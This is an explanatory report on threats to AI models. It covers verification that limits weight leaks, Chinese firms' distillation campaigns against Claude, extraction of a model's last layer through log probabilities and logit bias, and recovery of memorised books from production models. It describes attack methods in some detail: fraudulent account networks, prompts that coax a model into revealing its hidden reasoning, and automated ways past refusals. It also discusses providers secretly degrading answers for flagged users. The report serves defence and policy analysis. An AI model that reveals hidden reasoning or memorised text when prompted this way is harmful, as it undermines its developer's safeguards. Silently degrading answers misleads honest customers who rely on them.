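Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to reduce s, the share of outgoing data that can carry anything stolen. A language model chooses each token partly at random, and the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. With the same weights, question and seed, the model should give almost the same answer. Under their proposal, a trusted server keeps the seeds, re-runs a random sample of the answers and flags tokens that the model would not have chosen.

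The repeated answers do not match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload. In experiments, about 2% of tokens could come out in more than one way. The checker has to tolerate this variation, which is the only place a thief can hide data. If the checker would accept k different tokens at some point in an answer, that point can carry at most log₂ k bits of stolen data, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. Adding up these limits gives an upper limit on the total leak, whatever method the thief uses, provided the scheme's other assumptions are true.

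The tests covered four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. For the largest model, the ceiling on stolen data was below 0.5% of the information in the answers, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service that sends out about 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

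The checks take fairly little compute, because reading a finished answer in one pass uses the hardware about three to five times as efficiently as writing it did. The owner can also check only a sample. At 2 kilobytes per message, 1 terabyte is 500 million messages. If 1% of them carried stolen data, a random 0.02% sample would include, on average, about 1,000 of those.

The 200-day estimate assumes that the weights cannot be compressed. With the 14-fold compression that Brown and colleagues demonstrated, the same theft would take about two weeks, and with 32-fold compression about six days. Verification remains valuable because it also slows the compressed theft 200-fold. In the formula from Brown and colleagues, lowering s from 0.1 to 0.005 lengthens the theft from 188 to 3,750 days and leaves the thief a 2% chance of success. Combining the two studies this way gives only a rough estimate,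 since they do not measure the share in quite the same way. Rinberg and colleagues tested only text, so their results do not establish a ceiling for images or speech.

The scheme's false-alarm rate is unclear. For the largest model, the abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but the introduction gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. A million honest tokens would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. Rinberg and colleagues leave each security team to decide how many suspicious tokens from one user or machine should start an investigation.

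The ceiling also holds only if the checking server and the logs are trustworthy, the thief cannot predict which answers that server will re-run, and the weights cannot leave by another route. An intruder who controlled both the answering server and the checking server could defeat the scheme completely, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating the checking server, with an air gap if necessary.

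The study has a co-author at Anthropic, which has since built a related system. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports in an October 2026 update that a prototype now runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company had a different aim, which was to detect attackers who secretly modify a model after training, to sabotage its work or make the model serve their own ends. A check strict enough to limit leaks should also catch many such changes, but one that catches a swapped model may still tolerate enough variation for a slow leak. Anthropic has given no leakage figure for its prototype.

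The October update also describes steps towards isolating the weights from outside networks. In May, Anthropic had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its staff, and it planned to run models for users or staff in isolated environments "in the near future". These environments must still let answers out, so they would need an egress limit. Anthropic said the prototype work had not focused on corresponding physical security, but it added a separate goal for the physical security of its data centres.

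## Copying a model through its own answers: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

An egress limit has to let a model's answers through because customers pay for them. Three US government agencies say that Chinese AI companies have collected those answers in bulk since late 2024 and trained their own models on them. The companies posed as ordinary customers, using accounts opened under false identities, so they did not need to reach a server that held weights.

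### How distillation works

In distillation, the model that learns is called the student and the one it imitates is called the teacher. A developer who wants to copy someone else's model would typically proceed like this:

1. The developer picks the skills it wants, such as programming, and gathers many thousands of tasks that call for them.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher through ordinary paid access and saves the answers.
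3. It throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the code in them.
4. It trains the student on the remaining pairs of tasks and answers. Each pair adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's answer.
5. It tests the student and collects more answers wherever the student is still weak.

The student has its own weights from the start, often with a different number and arrangement from the teacher's. It ends up with similar behaviour, not a similar file. The answer checks that Rinberg and colleagues proposed would not catch distillation, because every answer is genuine. (Recovering a model's exact parameters through queries is a different attack, which the next section covers.)

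The most valuable text to copy is the model's reasoning, in which it works through a problem before answering. Anthropic measured the reasoning's value by training student models on output from Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

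A teacher model can also help train another model by grading work rather than supplying answers to imitate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a set of criteria. Such grades can be used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### The accusations and the replies

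Anthropic published that account on 23 February 2026. It accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, nearly four fifths of the total, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, less than 1%, to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had matched network addresses, technical details of the requests and shared infrastructure, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. It said it traced the request details to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched them to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model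 within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence is strong if Anthropic described it accurately, but Anthropic did not publish the records.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that he wrote in a memo that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The administration promised to share intelligence with American developers and to "explore" ways to hold the culprits accountable.

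A larger campaign had begun the day before, according to Anthropic. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, the company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new figures and named seven companies.

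| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
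| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The accusation does not seem to have slowed Alibaba down. The campaign in the June letter totalled 28.8 million exchanges, an average of 640,000 a day. Even if the later count includes all of these, at least 122 million remain for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Part of the increase may be older traffic that Anthropic only later traced to Alibaba.

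On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Five of these companies also appear in Anthropic's September list. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies counted billions of tokens taken from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and listed 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offered no direct evidence that the government directed the companies.

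Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Alibaba also did not immediately reply to the June accusation. Nobody has therefore tested the evidence in public, and much of it comes from a company that competes with the accused and favours tighter controls on selling them chips.

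### Why account controls did not stop the traffic

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese developer cannot simply open a company account. The developers instead went through resellers known as transfer stations, which pass on a customer's requests from accounts that appear to be in other countries. Moonshot used a network of 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan.

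Distillers are only some of the resellers' customers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a market of Chinese academics, students, programmers and hobbyists who pay 70–90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they share one subscription among many users, collect free sign-up credits, and sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. SenseTime bought such records. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, and this reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The regional ban may therefore have helped distillers a little by sending ordinary users to resellers who keep copies of their conversations.

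Identity checks make each account more expensive to open. Providers may ask for a phone number, a payment card or a live scan of the customer's face. Resellers supply foreign numbers and forged documents, and when those fail, their agents travel to poor countries and recruit real people to pass the check in person. Some distillers used stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use an account. A key stolen from a legitimate company bypasses the identity check because the company has already passed it.

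Rate limits cap what one account can request in a given time, so a distiller needs many accounts. But the caps have to leave room for busy customers, and a large campaign can stay well under them. Based on the exchanges in the June letter, Alibaba's 25,000 accounts averaged about 26 a day each, fewer than many programmers send in a morning. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests through its network in one ten-day period, or between five and six a day per account. Alibaba was much less careful at its peak, when more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, an average of up to 850 each, which a provider could notice more easily.

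Pattern detection identifies these accounts by what they have in common. One request to analyse some data is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-copies are suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts with the same payment details. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts this way, some within two hours of their first attempt, according to 许. It tries to trace each account to the organisation behind it, so that it can close all of that organisation's accounts together.

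Distillation continued because banned accounts were easy to replace. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool, which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One proxy network described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The questions came from many people doing real work, so their content would not look like distillation. Anthropic eventually discovered the practice, which suggests that evidence about accounts and networks can expose distillation even when the content of the requests reveals little. The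 practice also exposed customers' confidential data. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company unknowingly sent Anthropic live passwords from several companies.

A provider also sees only the traffic that reaches it. The companies spread requests across the developers' own services, cloud hosts and aggregators that remove identifying details, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Pooling the records of several providers would expose more of each network. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says that American developers limited what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust law lets competitors exchange, and it calls for official guidance.

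### Hiding the reasoning

A student model learns more from another model's reasoning than from its answers alone, so developers now try to withhold the reasoning. Claude shows customers only a summary, along with a coded reference that Anthropic's servers can use to look up the full text when the conversation continues.

This removed the easiest source of training data, and distillers responded by getting the model to reveal its reasoning. Each of Alibaba's requests included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Others asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into another language. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded references and had Claude turn them back into text in a new session. One developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A defence that stops 99.9%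 of techniques would still let about twelve through in a test of that size.

Anthropic closed these routes and made trying them more expensive. New accounts can no longer edit the conversation before Claude's reasoning, and older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage detector looks for extraction attempts and wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, which makes a test of 12,000 techniques less attractive but means customers are occasionally charged for legitimate requests that were wrongly blocked.

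Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. This figure covers only the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which Anthropic said was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before" (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026)). Distillers can still collect ordinary answers and summaries, and the student model trained on summaries was still capable at programming. The figure also excludes any extraction that Anthropic has not detected.

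If the reduction applied evenly to Alibaba's peak traffic, the remaining 1–10% would still amount to between 30,000 and 300,000 useful exchanges a day. At that rate, Alibaba would match DeepSeek's whole February total within five days.

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that the defences work, though it comes from one anonymous source. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in late November a person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. The same person expected new American limits on overseas computing power to delay it further.

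One company's defences also push distillers towards others. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, which its staff judged easier. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that researchers had found a flaw in an OpenAI service that let them move reasoning traces between models.

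Distillers are also paying customers. Anthropic says that refusing them has meant giving up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. A provider under more financial pressure may decide to check less closely for distillation.

### Giving suspected distillers altered answers

In September, the three agencies recommended better detection and more sharing of intelligence and, more contentiously, advised developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, according to MeriTalk. A developer could make the reasoning shallower, reach the right answer by another route or vary the style. It would not tell the account holder, but it would tell legitimate safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes that affect them.

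The argument for changing answers secretly is that a banned distiller knows to open another account, while one who is unaware of the change may keep training on worse data. Some of these changes would also do little harm to honest customers, since a correct answer in an unusual style is still correct. Shallower reasoning would harm them more, because it makes mistakes more likely.

When distillers are rare, even a detector with a very low error rate can flag more honest customers than distillers. In an invented example, a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 distillers and 999 honest customers. Those honest customers would probably include companies that send large volumes of similar requests and researchers who run the same test many times, because their traffic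 looks most like distillation.

If a provider quietly gives worse answers to a customer its detector has wrongly flagged, the customer may rely on them in a product or a medical decision without knowing that anything is wrong. The provider also loses the complaints that an open refusal could prompt, which would help it correct the detector.

Honest customers may also be less likely than distillers to notice that their answers have been secretly degraded. Zhipu already used Claude to score and filter its training data. A distiller that does this, or that sends tasks with known answers through several accounts, has a fair chance of noticing that one account's answers have become worse. When a distiller forwards its own customers' questions, those customers receive the worse answers.

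Anthropic had already tried hidden measures for a related purpose, to help enforce its ban on building competing models. In June it announced that some safeguards in Fable 5 would reduce the model's effectiveness without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes its estimate that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its measures against distillation attempts were visible at that time. Showing every customer only a summary of the reasoning avoids false suspicion, but everyone loses a chance to check how the model reached its answer.

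### What the terms of service add

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. That may be enough to stop a company with American offices and lawyers from distilling Claude. The terms also let Anthropic close an account without proving a crime. But they have little effect on a company that has already decided to lie about its identity.

To win a claim for breach of contract, Anthropic would first have to show who agreed to the terms. The name on the account may be false, and the person behind it may be a reseller with no formal link to the developer that ordered the work. A developer that buys recorded conversations, as SenseTime did, may never have agreed to the terms at all. Anthropic would then have to show that the answers went into a particular model and what it lost as a result. The distiller may have paid the normal price for its tokens, in which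 case the loss is the later business that goes to the copy, and a court may find that hard to value.

Copyright probably adds little protection, because it requires a human author, and a model's answers, like its weights, may not have one. Providers' terms also commonly give the customer any rights in the output. Even a valid copyright in the answers might not cover the student model, which usually learns to write like its teacher without storing many of the teacher's sentences.

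Trade secret law is more promising but has not been tested against distillation. A company cannot easily claim that answers it sells to anyone are secret, and American law lets people study a product they have bought to learn how it works, though not obtain a secret by deception. In 2020 a federal appeals court held, in a case about a database of insurance quotes, that using a bot to copy public quotes in bulk can be improper even though anyone may request a single quote. A developer has a stronger claim to hidden reasoning than to ordinary answers, because it actively conceals the reasoning and the distiller has to trick the model to get it. Using stolen cards and API keys is a crime regardless of the terms of service, though prosecutors would still have to find the people who used them.

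An American judgment is also hard to enforce against a company whose staff and assets are in China. Alibaba is the most exposed of those accused, because it does business in the United States and its shares trade in New York, as Anthropic pointed out to the senators. Even so, no developer appears to have sued any of the named companies for distillation. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit when it made its first accusations in February, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

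The US government has more power to penalise distillers, but it has mostly held back. Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation when Osmonbekov (2026) reviewed them in June. In April, a House committee approved a bill that would require the government to publish a list of distillers and would let the president decide whether to sanction them. Just Security defends this discretion as a source of leverage in negotiations.

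In June, officials from several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had still not used the list against Chinese developers over distillation. Congress was considering bans on government use of Chinese models, and one would also cover models distilled from them.

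A rule that took effect on 19 November may harm the accused companies more than any of these measures. It requires a licence before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. However, the rule is not a penalty for distillation, because it applies whether or not a company has copied anyone.

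### How much the copies owe to the originals

Kratsios argued in April that foreign developers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He wrote that companies relying on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). The agencies' September advisory called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Both claims can be true, since a model can depend heavily on distillation and still fall short of the model it copies. Neither claim establishes how good the Chinese models would be without distillation.

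The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a model gains from them. 150,000 exchanges are a tiny fraction of the nearly 15 trillion tokens of text on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, but developers teach a model to reason in a later stage that needs far fewer examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones would be a sizeable addition. Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

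Full reasoning was worth 8.6 points more than summaries in Anthropic's tests, but measuring what distillation as a whole contributed would also require the same student model's score before it had seen any of Claude's output. In the spring, Just Security noted that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer.

The agencies' main example is weaker than it looks. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. It does leave out the cost of data and earlier research, as DeepSeek said when it published the figure. But most of the American models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after V3 and R1 first appeared, in December 2024 and January 2025. DeepSeek can only have used those models' answers to train later versions.

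The delay at Z.ai is better evidence that distillation matters, because it came when access became harder. A company that gained nothing from Claude's reasoning would not fall behind without it. But Z.ai's engineers are evidently doing more than copying, since the company released another model in the same week, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models several times its size because of a new design.

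Many people mocked Anthropic's February complaint because American developers had trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. The previous September, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Distillation is also common in legitimate research, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early work on reasoning built on Google's Gemini.

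The objection does not excuse stolen payment cards or forged identities, but it weakens the claim that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself. Developers can answer that distillers agreed to terms that forbade it, whereas most authors whose work is on the web never made an agreement with an AI company. That distinction is fair in contract law, but it may sound odd to authors, who had no chance to set terms. American developers are also in an awkward position in court, because the more successfully they argue that training on copyrighted text is lawful, the less they can rely on copyright against a company that trains on their models' output.

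## What queries can recover: model parameters and training text

Distillation only imitates a model, but queries can also recover exact parts of the original, including one layer of its weights and some of its training text. The layer has so far been of little use to thieves, but the text can matter much more because some of it belongs to other people.

### Recovering the last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) were the first to extract exact weights from commercial language models through ordinary paid access. They worked with OpenAI's permission on models that are now obsolete, but their method still shows which interface features leak information about a model's weights.

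To choose its next token, a language model first turns the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. It then multiplies g by a matrix W, its last layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W × g

If the vocabulary has l tokens, z contains l scores, and W has l rows and h columns. In practice h is much smaller than l. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

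The attack works because the model's hidden size, h, is smaller than its vocabulary. Suppose a model has a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each list of five scores is then a weighted sum of the two columns of the output matrix W. Once an outsider has two lists that are not multiples of each other, every later list is a weighted sum of those two. The outsider can find h by counting how many lists it takes before new ones stop adding anything. Rounding errors keep real lists from fitting this pattern exactly, so the attack uses singular value decomposition, a standard method that ranks the independent directions in a set of lists by size. The sizes drop sharply after about the h-th direction.

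The same calculation recovers the last layer in the form W × G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. Queries cannot remove all of this uncertainty, because rotating the hidden vectors and applying the opposite rotation to W would leave every score unchanged.

OpenAI's interface did not show the scores themselves. It returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens. A token's log probability is its score minus an amount that is the same for every token in that reply. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the usual favourite, R. For each token i they could then calculate

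z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

where y is the log probability that the interface returned. By repeating this with other groups of four, they obtained all the scores relative to R. Finding only the hidden size was cheaper, because it required the scores of slightly more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer | Typical error per weight |
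|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The table gives the errors that remain after the best choice of G. In tests on open models, a layer of random weights had an error of about 0.02, roughly thirty to forty times as large. The abstract's estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo fits only the instruct version, since the chat version would have cost four times as much.

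The thief gets very little of the model for this money. In LLaMA 65B, the last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. The hidden size may interest a competitor more, because it is a clue to the size of the whole model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) developed a very similar method at the same time and measured a hidden size of between 4,600 and 4,650 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two, and that the model had about 7 billion active parameters. The parameter estimate rests on a long chain of inference, and OpenAI has not published the number needed to check it.

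The method does not extend to lower layers because they contain nonlinear steps, so their outputs are not simple weighted sums. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) argues that the model's answers also lack much of the information needed to recover these layers. In a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one lower matrix could change without altering any output, because the inputs never exercised them. Khilar did not prove that large models have the same property. For now, distillation is a better way to copy a model's abilities.

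### What the providers changed, and what customers lost

The researchers warned the affected providers in December 2023. Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says that Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited how customers could combine a bias with log probabilities. Anthropic had never let customers set a bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

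The changes made the attack more expensive but still possible. An attacker who can set a bias but can't see probabilities can still raise a token's score until the model outputs that token. The bias needed reveals how far the token's original score was below the top token's. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this raises the cost about tenfold. Finlayson and colleagues, using a less efficient method, estimated that attacking a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $16,384 without log probabilities and $512 with them. Both sums are small for an attacker in RAND's OC3 class, which has up to $1 million to spend.

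The change also affected honest customers. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, one customer reported that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the log probabilities returned. The customer had been using a bias to see the probabilities of particular tokens and asked for a workaround. Removing the bias feature would stop the known attacks, but customers also use it to block unwanted words and control the form of an answer. A list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of these uses and prevent the attack.

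Log probabilities also help customers check whether a provider has changed its model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used them to detect unannounced changes, even a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or $332 for the two alternatives the paper tested. Hiding log probabilities to protect one layer of a model therefore makes it harder for customers to notice when the provider swaps or alters that model.

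Many providers still return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them, including every available xAI model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models among those that expose the top 20 log probabilities. Even these 20 values can reveal a little about how a model runs. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out from a single reply which number format a model uses for its scores.

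Recovering the last layer more completely is far more expensive. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so the possible hidden vectors lie on a sphere and the scores lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Fitting the ellipsoid would narrow the unknown G to a rotation. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that the queries would cost $1,056 for babbage-002, $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. For the largest model, the calculation would also take thousands of years with the paper's method, though this figure is a rough extrapolation.

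Earlier methods recovered only the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used rounding to recover the scores' actual values from the chosen tokens alone. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. An attacker can choose a bias that pushes a score past a power of two, and the rounding then affects which token is chosen. If the attacker knows roughly what range the scores fall in, 52 queries are enough to recover two of them exactly.

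Chen and Gong used this to recover the complete last layer of a small model, again up to an unknown G. They tested the attack only on open models they ran themselves, so their results do not show what a commercial service would leak. They also found a fix that has little effect on customers: the provider subtracts the highest score from all the others before adding the bias, which removes the common amount. In their tests, this removed every difference they could observe and did not change the chosen tokens. Customers who can set a bias can still recover the differences between scores.

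Adding random noise to the scores would protect the layer's parameters better than it would hide the layer's size. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the method still found the correct hidden size when the noise was as large as the scores. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changes to the scores meant to hide the size as well. Honest customers would also receive the altered scores, so a provider would have to weigh the harm to them against the value of protecting a fairly minor secret.

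### Training text that a model has memorised

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in a form that someone can recover from the model's answers. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from known training text and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly. Google also uses a looser version that accepts a continuation that differs by up to 10%.

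Outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on, so they have to infer it from how long a stretch of the model's output matches existing text. A model is extremely unlikely to produce 50 consecutive tokens of a particular web page by chance. All such tests give a lower limit on how much training text can be recovered, since a passage that one prompt fails to elicit may appear in response to another.

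In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, by using simple, repetitive prompts to get past its safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest exact passage had slightly over 4,000 characters. The prompts contained no part of the recovered text, so an attacker could come across someone's private information without knowing it was there.

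Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all since replaced by newer models. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a published automated method to get past the refusals.

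They measured success as the share of the book's words that they recovered. To exclude chance resemblances, they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
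| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, and the researchers had mostly chosen titles that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised heavily. As a check, they also tested a novel published after the models' training, and none of the four models could continue even its opening. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each.

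Even the 4% recovered from GPT-4.1 amounted to about 3,200 words. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more by starting again at each chapter and repeating refused requests.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four providers on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message; the researchers mention no acknowledgement from xAI. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

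Few readers would pay $120 for an imperfect copy of a novel, so lost book sales are probably not the main concern. The developer's legal risk is larger. Judges in two American cases found that training can be fair use, but noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. A German court held that the memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. Private text has no cheaper published edition, and its extraction harms the person it describes.

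### Duplicates, refusals and filters

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training, because models memorise repeated text more readily. This works best on exact copies, but a famous novel also appears in quotations, reprints and slightly different editions, which are harder to match. Developers also often choose to train a model on their best sources several times.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests for protected text, is probably part of the reason so little of this text was extracted from GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 sometimes answered a request that it had refused earlier. An attacker who can try thousands of times needs only a few such lapses.

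An output filter checks an answer before the customer receives it. Gemini's interface sometimes stopped returning text and gave a rule against reciting copyrighted material as the reason, but the researchers found settings and wording that avoided most of these interruptions. A filter must also be able to identify the text it should block. A provider can list well-known books but cannot easily list every private letter in its training data, and a small change in wording may defeat an exact match.

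Refusals and filters help protect memorised training text, but they do not remove it from the weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter and train away the refusals.

A provider that tests any of these measures learns only how much text its own testers recovered, not how much a better attack would recover, as the second round of tests on GPT-4.1 illustrates. To get a limit that applies to every attack, the developer has to change how it trains the model.

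### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. In the usual method, the training program calculates how each record would change the weights, caps the size of each change, and adds random noise to the total. One record's effect is then hard to distinguish from the noise.

The guarantee compares training on a dataset D with training on D′, which is the same except that one record is missing. For any set S of possible finished models,

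Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

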